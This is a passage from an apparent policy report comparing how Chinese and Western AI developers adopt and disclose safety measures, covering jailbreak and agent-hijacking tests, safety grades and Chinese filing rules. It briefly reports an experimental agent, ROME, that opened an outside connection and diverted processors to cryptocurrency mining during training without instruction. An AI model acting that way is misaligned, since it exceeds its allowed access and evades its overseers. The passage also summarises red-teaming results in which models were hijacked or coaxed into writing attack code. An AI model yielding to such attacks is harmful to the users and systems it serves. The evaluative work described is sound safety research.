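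Readers cannot tell from the ratio how often the attacks worked. Twelve times a rate of 0.5% is 6%, which a cautious business might tolerate, while twelve times 5% is 60%, which would make the agent unusable for anything sensitive. American models are also vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Failure rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A developer with weak defences is therefore exposed to attacks developed against its competitors.

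Hijacking harms the user, so it matters even to a company whose staff would never ask for anything harmful. R1's safety report did not cover it. That omission was understandable in early 2025, because Guo and colleagues say the original R1 could not use tools such as search engines. The same omission would be harder to excuse for V4, which DeepSeek trained on agent tasks.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V3.1 was less resistant to both jailbreaks and hijacking than R1-0528, even though it came out about three months later and was the most capable of the three DeepSeek models tested.

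### Is the comparison fair?

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights, so it did not test the service that DeepSeek's customers use. Only the open-weight models can have been run this way, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. DeepSeek's models were therefore attacked without the company's filter in place, while the closed American models may have been protected by their developers' filters.

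CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the following July, explicitly describes this arrangement. For its safety and security tests, CAISI used the closed American models with their service-level safeguards on, as the public gets them. It downloaded the Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, and added no safeguards. CAISI warns that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safety and security.

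Comparing DeepSeek's bare weights with the filtered GPT-5 service is fair for a hospital deciding whether to download one or pay for the other, because those are the products it would get. The same comparison is misleading for someone who wants to know which company trains its models better, because some of the difference may come from filters. It may also exaggerate the danger for someone who uses DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek's own tests suggest that its filter makes a big difference, although they used different questions from CAISI's.

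Including gpt-oss makes the comparison more useful because it is also an open-weight model. CAISI's published summary gives only a combined figure of 8% for the four American models. If that is a simple average, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three models refused everything. That is about a third of R1-0528's rate, which would mean that most of the gap between DeepSeek and gpt-oss comes from the models themselves. The hijacking result is harder to use this way because CAISI compares DeepSeek there with "frontier" American models, a group that may not include gpt-oss.

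The later assessment supports the same conclusion. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek V4. It also ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without extra safeguards. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4 had a filter, so a missing filter can't explain the difference between them.

The other objection is that CAISI, which did the testing, has an incentive to choose tests on which American models do well and to put the worst results first, and outsiders can't repeat the private tests. CAISI's job includes securing and advancing American leadership in AI, and it carried out the evaluation under a plan in which the government told it to study Chinese models. In its announcement, CAISI calls them "adversary AI". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and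 shortsighted." The announcement also reports how often the models repeat misleading Chinese government narratives, which is reasonable to measure but has little to do with whether they help criminals.

Still, the results are probably not due to bias. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and run the public tests, so an invented result would be risky. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. Its evaluation of V4 Pro found the model cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 found that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. Most importantly, DeepSeek's own paper reports a gap in the same direction, with the unfiltered R1 giving more unsafe answers than any other model in the company's comparison. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on which jailbreaks and American models the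 testers chose.

### V4 on DeepSeek's own service

In May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but failed almost completely under adversarial pressure (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*).

The refusals are good evidence that DeepSeek still uses safety training. V4 is therefore close to a case of adoption without disclosure, since its report has no separate section on safety. The training stops people who ask plainly, including curious teenagers and people acting on impulse, and V4-Pro would have had a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of direct requests. But the training does very little against someone willing to make a modest effort to get around it.

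Struppek and colleagues' attacks succeeded through DeepSeek's official developer interface, so their result also bears on the dispute over CAISI's method. If DeepSeek runs its filter on that interface, the attacks got past both the filter and the model. If it doesn't, customers who build products on DeepSeek's service have no more protection than people who download the weights. The consumer app could still be safer, because DeepSeek may filter it differently.

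FAR.AI tested only one model, so its results can't show how far V4-Pro is behind its competitors under the same attacks. The harm a model can do also depends on its ability, and CAISI (2026) put V4 about eight months behind the most capable American models. None of these tests covered V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's current flagship.

A clearer answer would require testing the same model with the same direct and adversarial prompts, on both the downloaded weights and the hosted service. DeepSeek came closest to this with R1, but it chose the questions itself. CAISI tested the weights and FAR.AI tested the service, but they used different models and prompts, so the difference between their results doesn't show how much the filter contributes today.

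### Why DeepSeek got a failing grade

DeepSeek received an overall F in the July 2026 FLI Index, with Fs in risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance, and a D- in each of current harms and information sharing. The reviewers were not unanimous about the Fs. Two D- grades and four zeros can't produce DeepSeek's overall score of 0.47, so at least one reviewer must have given it a grade above F in one of those four domains.

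DeepSeek received most of its low grades because it has not published a safety framework or answered the survey. The Future of Life Institute lists no recent progress for DeepSeek, but it finds something to praise at both Alibaba and Z.ai, which have not published frameworks either.

DeepSeek's D- in current harms is harder to attribute to a lack of disclosure, because that domain includes results from four sets of safety benchmarks that outsiders run. The grade is consistent with what CAISI and FAR.AI found. However, five of the domain's nine indicators cover other things, such as watermarks, user privacy and military use, so the grade doesn't only measure how DeepSeek's models behave.

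The Future of Life Institute chose its companies from a leaderboard of 11 April 2026, before V4 came out, so V4 played no part in DeepSeek's inclusion. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's continued investment in advanced AI. The reviewers could consider evidence up to 3 June, by which time V4 was available. However, V4's report had no safety section, so the model was unlikely to raise a grade that depends so heavily on documents.

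## Qwen, GLM and Kimi under Chinese rules

Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot must satisfy a Chinese regulator before they can offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China. To do so, they filter their training data, train the model for safety and test it against set pass marks, but they don't have to publish the results, so foreign readers see only part of their safety work. The compulsory work deals mostly with prohibited content, and much less with the severe harms emphasized in Western system cards.

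### What the three companies publish

Alibaba's most useful safety publication is probably the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a downloadable guard model. Most guard models label text as safe or unsafe, but Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for text that one operator might allow and another might block. A medical website and a children's game, for instance, could treat the same answer about drugs differently. The guard covers 119 languages and dialects. Outsiders can also get some idea from its labels of how Alibaba wants a model to behave, though much less than they can from Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

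Alibaba tested two uses for Qwen3Guard. In the first, the guard scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to give answers the guard classifies as safe. Alibaba reports that this made the model substantially safer while keeping it helpful. In the second, a streaming version checks an answer as the model writes it, so the service can intervene before the answer is finished. A downloaded copy of the model keeps the effect of the training but doesn't include the streaming check. These experiments don't establish that Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max this way or runs the guard on its own chatbot.

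Moonshot described its safety training in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. People wrote initial prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model turned these into more elaborate attempts to get harmful answers, the model being tested responded, and a third model judged the answers. Moonshot also compared Kimi K2 with DeepSeek and Qwen models under automated attacks.

That is more than Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5 gives about training methods, but Kimi K2 is several releases old. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to the risk consultancy AKE's *China* (2026). Safety training that was adequate for K2 may not be enough for a model this capable.

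Z.ai's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 included scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activity, mental health and privacy. Such a test shows whether a model can recognise the safer answer, but not whether it would write a harmful one on request or how it would act as an agent. Z.ai now puts much of its effort into agents, and the introduction to *GLM-5* (2026) presents new training methods for planning and self-correction over long tasks.

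Z.ai has said more about its models' cyber abilities. In August 2026 it opened a website claiming that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use. Z.ai presents its new model, GLM-5.3, as a way for defenders to find flaws before attackers do. A dangerous-capability evaluation would instead measure what an attacker could do with the same model. The number of flaws is only indirect evidence of that, but if Z.ai's claim is accurate, an attacker could probably do quite a lot with it.

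GLM's developer delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, as DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and is now holding back those of GLM-5.4 for "safety hardening". A frontier safety framework is supposed to produce decisions like these, but without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell which finding caused a delay or what would end it. A staged release also isn't strong evidence of caution, because it has a commercial benefit. Customers have to use a hosted service until the weights come out, as they did for 12 days with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

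During those 12 days, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that Moonshot was restricting Kimi's use for cyber offence. The effect after the release depends on whether Moonshot put filters on its service or trained refusals into the weights.

Outsiders have also tested these companies' models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But they usually test open weights after release, so the results can influence only the next model.

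The Chinese government may also take over some release decisions from the companies. In July 2026, officials discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). China had introduced new AI export controls by late October, though Concordia AI doesn't think they will end open-weight releases.

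### What the FLI reviewers found at Alibaba and Z.ai

The FLI Index covers Alibaba and Z.ai but not Moonshot. The two companies scored almost the same in July 2026, though the reviewers praised them for different things.

Alibaba's benchmark results were unexpectedly good, and the Future of Life Institute also credits the company with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. In a well-known example, Alibaba researchers reported that ROME, an experimental agent, had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency during training, without being told to do either. The first warning came from the company's network security system, and the team had not spotted the problem in its training results.

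Companies have little commercial reason to publish an incident like this, so the disclosure counts in Alibaba's favour. It also illustrates the value of having both the Qwen team and a separate security team work on safety, which the reviewers call Alibaba's two-layered strategy.

The reviewers called Z.ai, the only Chinese company to answer the survey, more transparent than its Chinese peers. They also noted that it had built some safety research into its products.

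The reviewers advised both companies to publish the safety frameworks they still lack, explain who is responsible for safety, and adopt a public whistleblowing policy. They also called deferring entirely to the government on the most extreme risks "complete passivity". Both companies nonetheless got a D- for safety frameworks, while DeepSeek got an F, so at least some reviewers seem to have credited practices that no formal framework describes.

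### How a company gets a chatbot approved

China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require a safety assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots.

1. The company checks and filters its training data, and trains the model for safety.
2. It builds a list of prohibited keywords and several banks of test questions.
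3. It tests the model and writes a safety assessment, sometimes with help from an outside evaluator.
4. It submits the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, along with its keyword list, test questions and other documents. Officials can test the service themselves.
5. If the provincial and national offices accept the filing, the regulator adds the service to a public list and the company can launch it.
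6. The company monitors the service after launch and assesses it again after important updates.

A business that builds an app on somebody else's approved model usually goes through a simpler registration.

The detailed tests come from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so companies would take a considerable risk by ignoring it. The organisations that drafted it include Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, but not Z.ai or Moonshot.

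| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
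| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

To pass both refusal tests, a model has to refuse at least 285 of 300 questions from the first test's bank and no more than 15 of 300 from the second's. A model that refused every question, or none, would pass only one of the tests.

Companies can't pass simply by blocking political subjects, because a model must answer questions about China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Its answers must also avoid the prohibited content that the first test checks for. Doing both is harder than plain censorship and probably takes a good deal of training.

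The 90% mark is fairly lenient, since a model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain a listed risk. But the standard defines a model's output as what it produces before any other processing, so a company apparently can't use a filter to reach 90%. With its filter off, DeepSeek's R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the company's own test questions, so it would have failed the official test if that test had been equally hard.

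Outsiders can't tell how hard the official test is, because each company builds its own question banks. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. A model trained on the same questions used in its final assessment could pass without being much safer on new ones. Companies have to update the questions at least monthly, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

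CSET's editors say it is unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

### Which harms the tests cover

The 31 risks come in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to services that need higher standards, such as medical advice.

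The list has no separate entry for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though a tester could mark instructions for a weapon as terrorism or a threat to national security. The test counts unacceptable answers and doesn't measure how much a model could help an attacker. A weak model and a very capable one could therefore get the same score, even though the capable model's bad answers would be far more dangerous.

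The list makes more sense as a continuation of China's internet regulation. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the prohibitions in an earlier draft generally matched the country's 2019 rules on online content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The standard's Chinese drafters used "security" in its English title, while CSET mostly translates the word as "safety". A Chinese company can therefore truthfully report a lot of work on *anquan* that a Western reader would call content moderation.

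The compulsory data filtering has the same emphasis. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, and it must filter the data it does use. Unlike the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, this would probably let through a scientific paper on a dangerous virus, since the paper contains no propaganda, pornography or slander. Chinese developers may therefore filter their data thoroughly and still leave in most of the knowledge that worries biosecurity researchers.

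The standard also requires every provider to have safeguards in the service around the model. Providers must scan users' messages with keywords, classifiers or other tools, suspend users who keep entering prohibited material, and have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Services suitable for children must let guardians limit children's use. By contrast, many of the safeguards at American companies began as voluntary measures.

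### Why foreigners see so little of this

Companies submit the assessment to the regulator. Under the standard, a company must tell users about the service's limitations, its models and algorithms, and the personal data it collects, but it doesn't have to disclose the model's score. A public registry lists the services that have completed the process, and researchers have used it to study the industry, as in *China's AI Landscape*. A listing shows that the regulator accepted a service, but not whether the model scored 91% or 99%.

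Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot are probably the industry's clearest case of developers adopting safety techniques without disclosing them. All three offer public chatbots in China, so under Chinese rules each has presumably filtered data, trained for safety, built question banks and written an assessment, whether or not its technical reports mention this work. A foreign researcher who reads only those reports will therefore underestimate how much safety work the companies have done.

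The same protections may not reach users abroad, because the 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A German company that downloads Qwen gets whatever safety training Alibaba put into the weights, but no keyword scanning or monitoring staff. Alibaba could also train the version it files with the regulator differently from the one it releases, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

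For models that run on users' own devices, the standard requires providers to include a security module that checks answers, keeps logs and receives new keyword lists whenever the device is online. This could work for a phone maker that controls the software, but a developer cannot impose it on someone who downloads only the model's weights.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, publishes some of its test results. In 2025 it tested 15 open-weight coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

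The tests covered ordinary failures, such as faulty code, and misuse. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced adversarial prompts and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

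These poor results come from an institute with no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad. They support the CAISI and FAR.AI findings that safety training in Chinese open-weight models is easy to get around. However, CAICT tested the models in mid-2025 or earlier, several generations before Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4, and did not include American models for comparison.

CAICT withheld the models' names from most of the results, but Ding's summary gives the number of models from each company. Eleven of the 15 models received a medium or high risk rating. Z.ai and DeepSeek had only six models between them, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have received one of those ratings. Z.ai's four models could include both of the high-risk ones or be the four safest in the test, so the results are of almost no use to a customer choosing between Qwen and GLM.

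CAICT also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. This finding is even harder to use, because the rate could have tripled from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, and CAICT did not name the model.

CAICT recruits participants with the help of an industry association, and it may keep their results anonymous because companies might stay away if they expected bad publicity. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. If companies can choose whether to enter, those that expect to do well are more likely to take part, so readers would learn little from named certificates about the companies that did not receive one.

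### Voluntary commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which helps CAICT find participants. They promised, among other things, to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to set up safety teams and to be open about what their models can and can't do.

The researcher Scott Singer saw this as a sign of "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes him but is more sceptical, arguing that the Communist Party's political goals severely limit what individual companies and scientists can do.

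Outsiders can't easily check promises this general. A company with two people working on safety could claim to have a safety team, and another could test its models thoroughly without publishing anything. The promise of openness is the easiest to check, and DeepSeek's V4 report has no safety section, which seems inconsistent with it.

The commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 are more specific. Signatories agreed to define levels of severe risk that they would not accept and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign, and it had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. Mistral also signed and got an F for safety frameworks, so the failure isn't limited to Chinese companies.

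Z.ai could build on a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also develops models, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must never cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

The laboratory also tested a range of Chinese and Western models against these lines. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Chinese researchers can clearly do this kind of evaluation, but the framework doesn't bind Alibaba, Z.ai or Moonshot, and it has little effect on their models unless they adopt it or a regulator makes them.

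### A compliance duty or a different kind of accountability?

Chinese companies may treat safety mainly as a legal obligation and do only what the filing requires. If so, the most severe risks get little attention because no test covers them.

According to AI Safety in China, CAICT itself acknowledges that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term.

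The other reading is that Chinese companies answer to the state instead of the public. An American company can publish a 200-page report and release the model the same day, and until recently no official could block the release. A Chinese chatbot can't legally launch until the regulator accepts it, and officials can inspect records that Western journalists and academics would never see. A Chinese company has less need to publish a safety framework, since the officials who could punish it already have its documents.

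For discrimination, privacy and illegal content, this second reading is fairly convincing. The pass marks apply to every provider, and a company can't drop them when a competitor gets ahead, as several American companies did with their pledges to pause. But the regulator answers to the Communist Party and also uses its powers for political control. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the country's technical standards for generative AI. A model may do well on the filing tests simply because it avoids criticizing the government.

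Accountability to the state seems much weaker for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who appears among the drafters of the national standard, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular adversarial testing and mainly rely on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government." That is close to self-regulation, but without the public documents that let outsiders criticise American companies.

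Compliance doesn't explain some of the companies' behaviour either. No publicly known rule required Z.ai to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 or Alibaba to write about ROME. Such examples are still few, and Z.ai may have delayed partly for commercial reasons, but they suggest that at least some people at these companies worry about more than passing the filing tests.

The government is also paying more attention to severe risks. In February 2025, China launched a network of institutions it describes as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In July 2026, President Xi Jinping warned about loss of control of AI at the World AI Conference. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI, but says it is doubtful that he meant the term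 as alignment researchers do.

Concordia AI, which released its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* report that same month, reported in its newsletter in September 2026 that the lead regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had issued a third version of its AI safety governance framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the second version, issued a year earlier, partly to capable agents and small open-weight models arriving faster than expected. These frameworks set out risks and principles rather than tests that a model can pass or fail.

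Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to go further and give the central government explicit power to suspend the development or release of AI systems that pose existential risks. But Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law. It would be quicker for TC260 to add severe risks to the national standard, with questions, samples and pass marks like those it already has for discrimination. Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot would then have to test for those risks before every major launch in China, though foreigners would still not see the scores.

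## xAI, Mistral, IBM and Nvidia

Chinese rules may explain some of what Chinese developers do, but xAI, Mistral, IBM and Nvidia are Western companies outside those rules, and they differ from one another at least as much. xAI and IBM are both large American companies, but xAI failed the FLI Index and IBM has the highest transparency score on record. Mistral is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more heavily than the United States, and it came last in the FLI Index. Nvidia has more money than the other three and discloses a lot about its training data but much less about severe risks. Neither a developer's country nor its size seems to explain weak adoption on its own.

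### xAI's thresholds and the missing procedure

xAI belongs to SpaceX and can't plausibly blame a lack of money. It also has a published framework, which in one respect is stricter than Anthropic's because it contains numbers. The August 2025 version aimed for a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it required the model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure, which is a remarkably lenient limit.

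The reviewers' main objection is to how the framework handles a model that misses these targets. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, the framework doesn't specify who decides on a release. It mentions safety training, system prompts and filters, but doesn't connect these to the thresholds. It also allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies.

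If a new Grok model answered 8% of the restricted questions, xAI could delay it, add a filter, limit it to trusted customers or release it anyway. An outsider couldn't show that any of these choices broke the framework, which is why the reviewers called the thresholds effectively non-binding.

The thresholds also apply to the risk that remains after xAI adds its protections, so a very dangerous model could pass if it had a good filter. That may be acceptable for a hosted service, but xAI has released the weights of some older Grok models, which people can run without the filter.

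xAI has published a framework, but it still got a D for safety frameworks, only a third of a letter grade above Alibaba and Z.ai, which have none. The reviewers gave it an F for current harms after reports that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and made nude images of real people, including minors. They also found no results on whether Grok could speed up AI research, weak efforts to bring out its full abilities in tests, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

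Some of this criticism may be out of date. The grading sheets cite the August 2025 framework, but xAI (2025) issued a new version that December and says it complies with California's law on frontier AI. That law requires a developer to describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If xAI is right, the December version should describe at least part of the missing procedure, though a written procedure could still leave xAI's leaders free to overrule it. xAI (2026) then replaced that version with one that took effect on 30 June, after the Institute had stopped collecting evidence.

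The California law applies only to large developers, those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. These developers must publish a framework. But all five companies with frameworks in the FLI Index had published one before the law took effect in January 2026, so the law can't be the only reason they wrote them, though it may stop the companies from withdrawing them.

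xAI has resisted another disclosure law. California also requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI sued to block this, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The company argues that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. Its record is consistent with the lawsuit, since it earned none of the 17 points for acquiring data and describing its properties in the 2025 Transparency Index.

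### Mistral and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters are meant for all such developers, while its third chapter, on safety and security, matters only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories. The twelve developers compared here divide as follows.

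| Signature | Developers |
|---|---|
| Whole Code | Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Not listed | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, Nvidia, Z.ai |

Meta openly declined to sign the EU code of practice, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The absence of the others is harder to interpret because the European Commission set no deadline for signing, and developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way.

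Signing the safety chapter is a poor guide to whether a company has published a framework. Meta has published one but didn't sign, and Mistral signed but hasn't published one. xAI did both, but its framework is hard to reconcile with the chapter, which asks signatories to base release decisions on whether systemic risks are acceptable and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company. These requirements are close to what the reviewers couldn't find in xAI's framework.

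Mistral may have done more than it has published. The safety chapter asks developers of systemic-risk models to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't generally require them to publish it in full. If any of Mistral's models qualifies, the AI Office could have an unpublished framework from the company. Mistral would then resemble a Chinese developer that files its safety assessment with a regulator and tells the public very little.

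Mistral discloses very little in its public documents. In the assessment by Wan and colleagues, its Medium 3 model earned none of the 34 points for the resources used to build it, such as data and computing power, none for basic information about the model, such as its size, and none of the five for risks. Mistral did much better on protections for customers who build products with its models, earning four of five points, compared with two for xAI and none for DeepSeek.

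This pattern suggests that Mistral largely expects its customers to handle safety, using tools it supplies. The Future of Life Institute reports a similar attitude in Mistral's defence work, where the company disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy its systems. It also found Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies it assessed about the severe risks of advanced AI. Mistral therefore has little reason to write a policy for those risks, and being based in Europe evidently hasn't changed that.

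Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to measures against child sexual abuse in how it develops, deploys and maintains its models. The commitment addresses a harm that already occurs, but it isn't a frontier safety framework and covers none of the severe risks that such a framework would.

A signature on the Code is weak evidence of openness. The seven full signatories in the Transparency Index averaged about 49 points and the other six companies about 31, but IBM and Writer account for most of this difference. Without them, the signatories averaged about 36.

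### What IBM discloses about Granite

IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. It makes six disclosures that no other company in the index makes. These include the names of the licensed data it used to train its model and code that lets others train and run the model. IBM also publishes the code and prompts for its risk tests, so outsiders can repeat them.

IBM estimates that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million: $4 million to process data, $2 million to search for good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for later training and related experiments. Only one other of the 13 companies, Writer, gives a comparable figure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what their models cost, although each could presumably work it out at least as easily as IBM.

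None of this shows that Granite has strong safeguards. A company reporting that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests earns the same point in the Transparency Index as one reporting 40%, even though the second company's model is much easier to misuse.

IBM missed five points in the index. One was for letting outsiders reproduce tests of its mitigations. Outsiders can repeat IBM's tests of what might go wrong with Granite, but they can't fully repeat its tests of how well the protections work. Another was for disclosing how far the training data overlaps with the test questions. No company in the index does either.

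Granite is also small, which makes openness cheaper. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. IBM trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations.

This is about 1/170 of California's threshold and 1/17 of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. IBM's signature on the Code is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a highly capable model. By the same measure, IBM has less reason than OpenAI to run expensive tests for biological weapons risks, and fewer secrets that a competitor would want.

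IBM offers safeguards as separate models, called Granite Guardian. They flag harms such as violence and social bias in prompts and answers, attempts to jailbreak the model, and answers that the supplied documents don't support. Flagging unsupported answers is useful to the kind of customer IBM sells to, such as a bank whose chatbot answers questions from the bank's own policies. IBM's high score doesn't show how many customers use these models.

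### Nvidia's model cards and safety data

Nvidia declined to take part in the Transparency Index, but it releases the weights of its Nemotron models, descriptions of their training, and much of the training data. Few companies of its size do this. Nvidia mainly sells the processors that other developers need, so it loses little if they copy its models and may even gain customers.

Nvidia's model cards list the training datasets and have separate sections on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. Much of the safety section follows a standard form. It lists the model's intended uses, refers users to the licence for restrictions, and reports that the company limited staff access to the training data. Operators cannot learn from it whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

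Nvidia has also published a policy, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which rates an AI system's risk by its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. In the FLI Index, every developer with a framework keeps its main models closed. Nvidia, which isn't in the index, has a risk policy even though its main models are open-weight.

Nvidia's most useful contribution is probably its safety data. Its Aegis 2.0 dataset contains 34,248 samples of exchanges between people and language models, with labels in 12 main categories of harm. People labelled the conversations, and a jury of several language models labelled the answers. Nvidia found that small guard models trained on this data performed competitively with leading ones trained on much larger datasets that are not licensed for commercial use. Nvidia has since released agent safety data too, including records of how agents behaved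 under attack.

Such data matters more for other developers than for Nvidia's own safety record, because they can adopt a safety technique without paying to create the data themselves. A count of the safety measures Nvidia applies to Nemotron does not include this benefit.

### How small developers borrow safety techniques

A company with five engineers can't hire hundreds of people to attack its model, but it doesn't need to, because it can borrow most of that work from others in one of three ways.

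The easiest way to adopt safety training is to build on a model that already has it. A start-up that wants a legal assistant might download Qwen, Llama or gpt-oss and fine-tune it on contracts. Its assistant then starts out with the refusals that Alibaba, Meta or OpenAI trained into the model. By the definition used here, the start-up has adopted safety training, although it may never have thought about it and has nothing to disclose.

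The start-up can also add a guard model, a second model that reads every message. Besides Llama Guard, the options include Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about whether a message breaks a policy written by the operator. The start-up could therefore write a policy that forbids its assistant from advising on criminal cases, and would not have to train anything. It would still have to pay for the extra computation.

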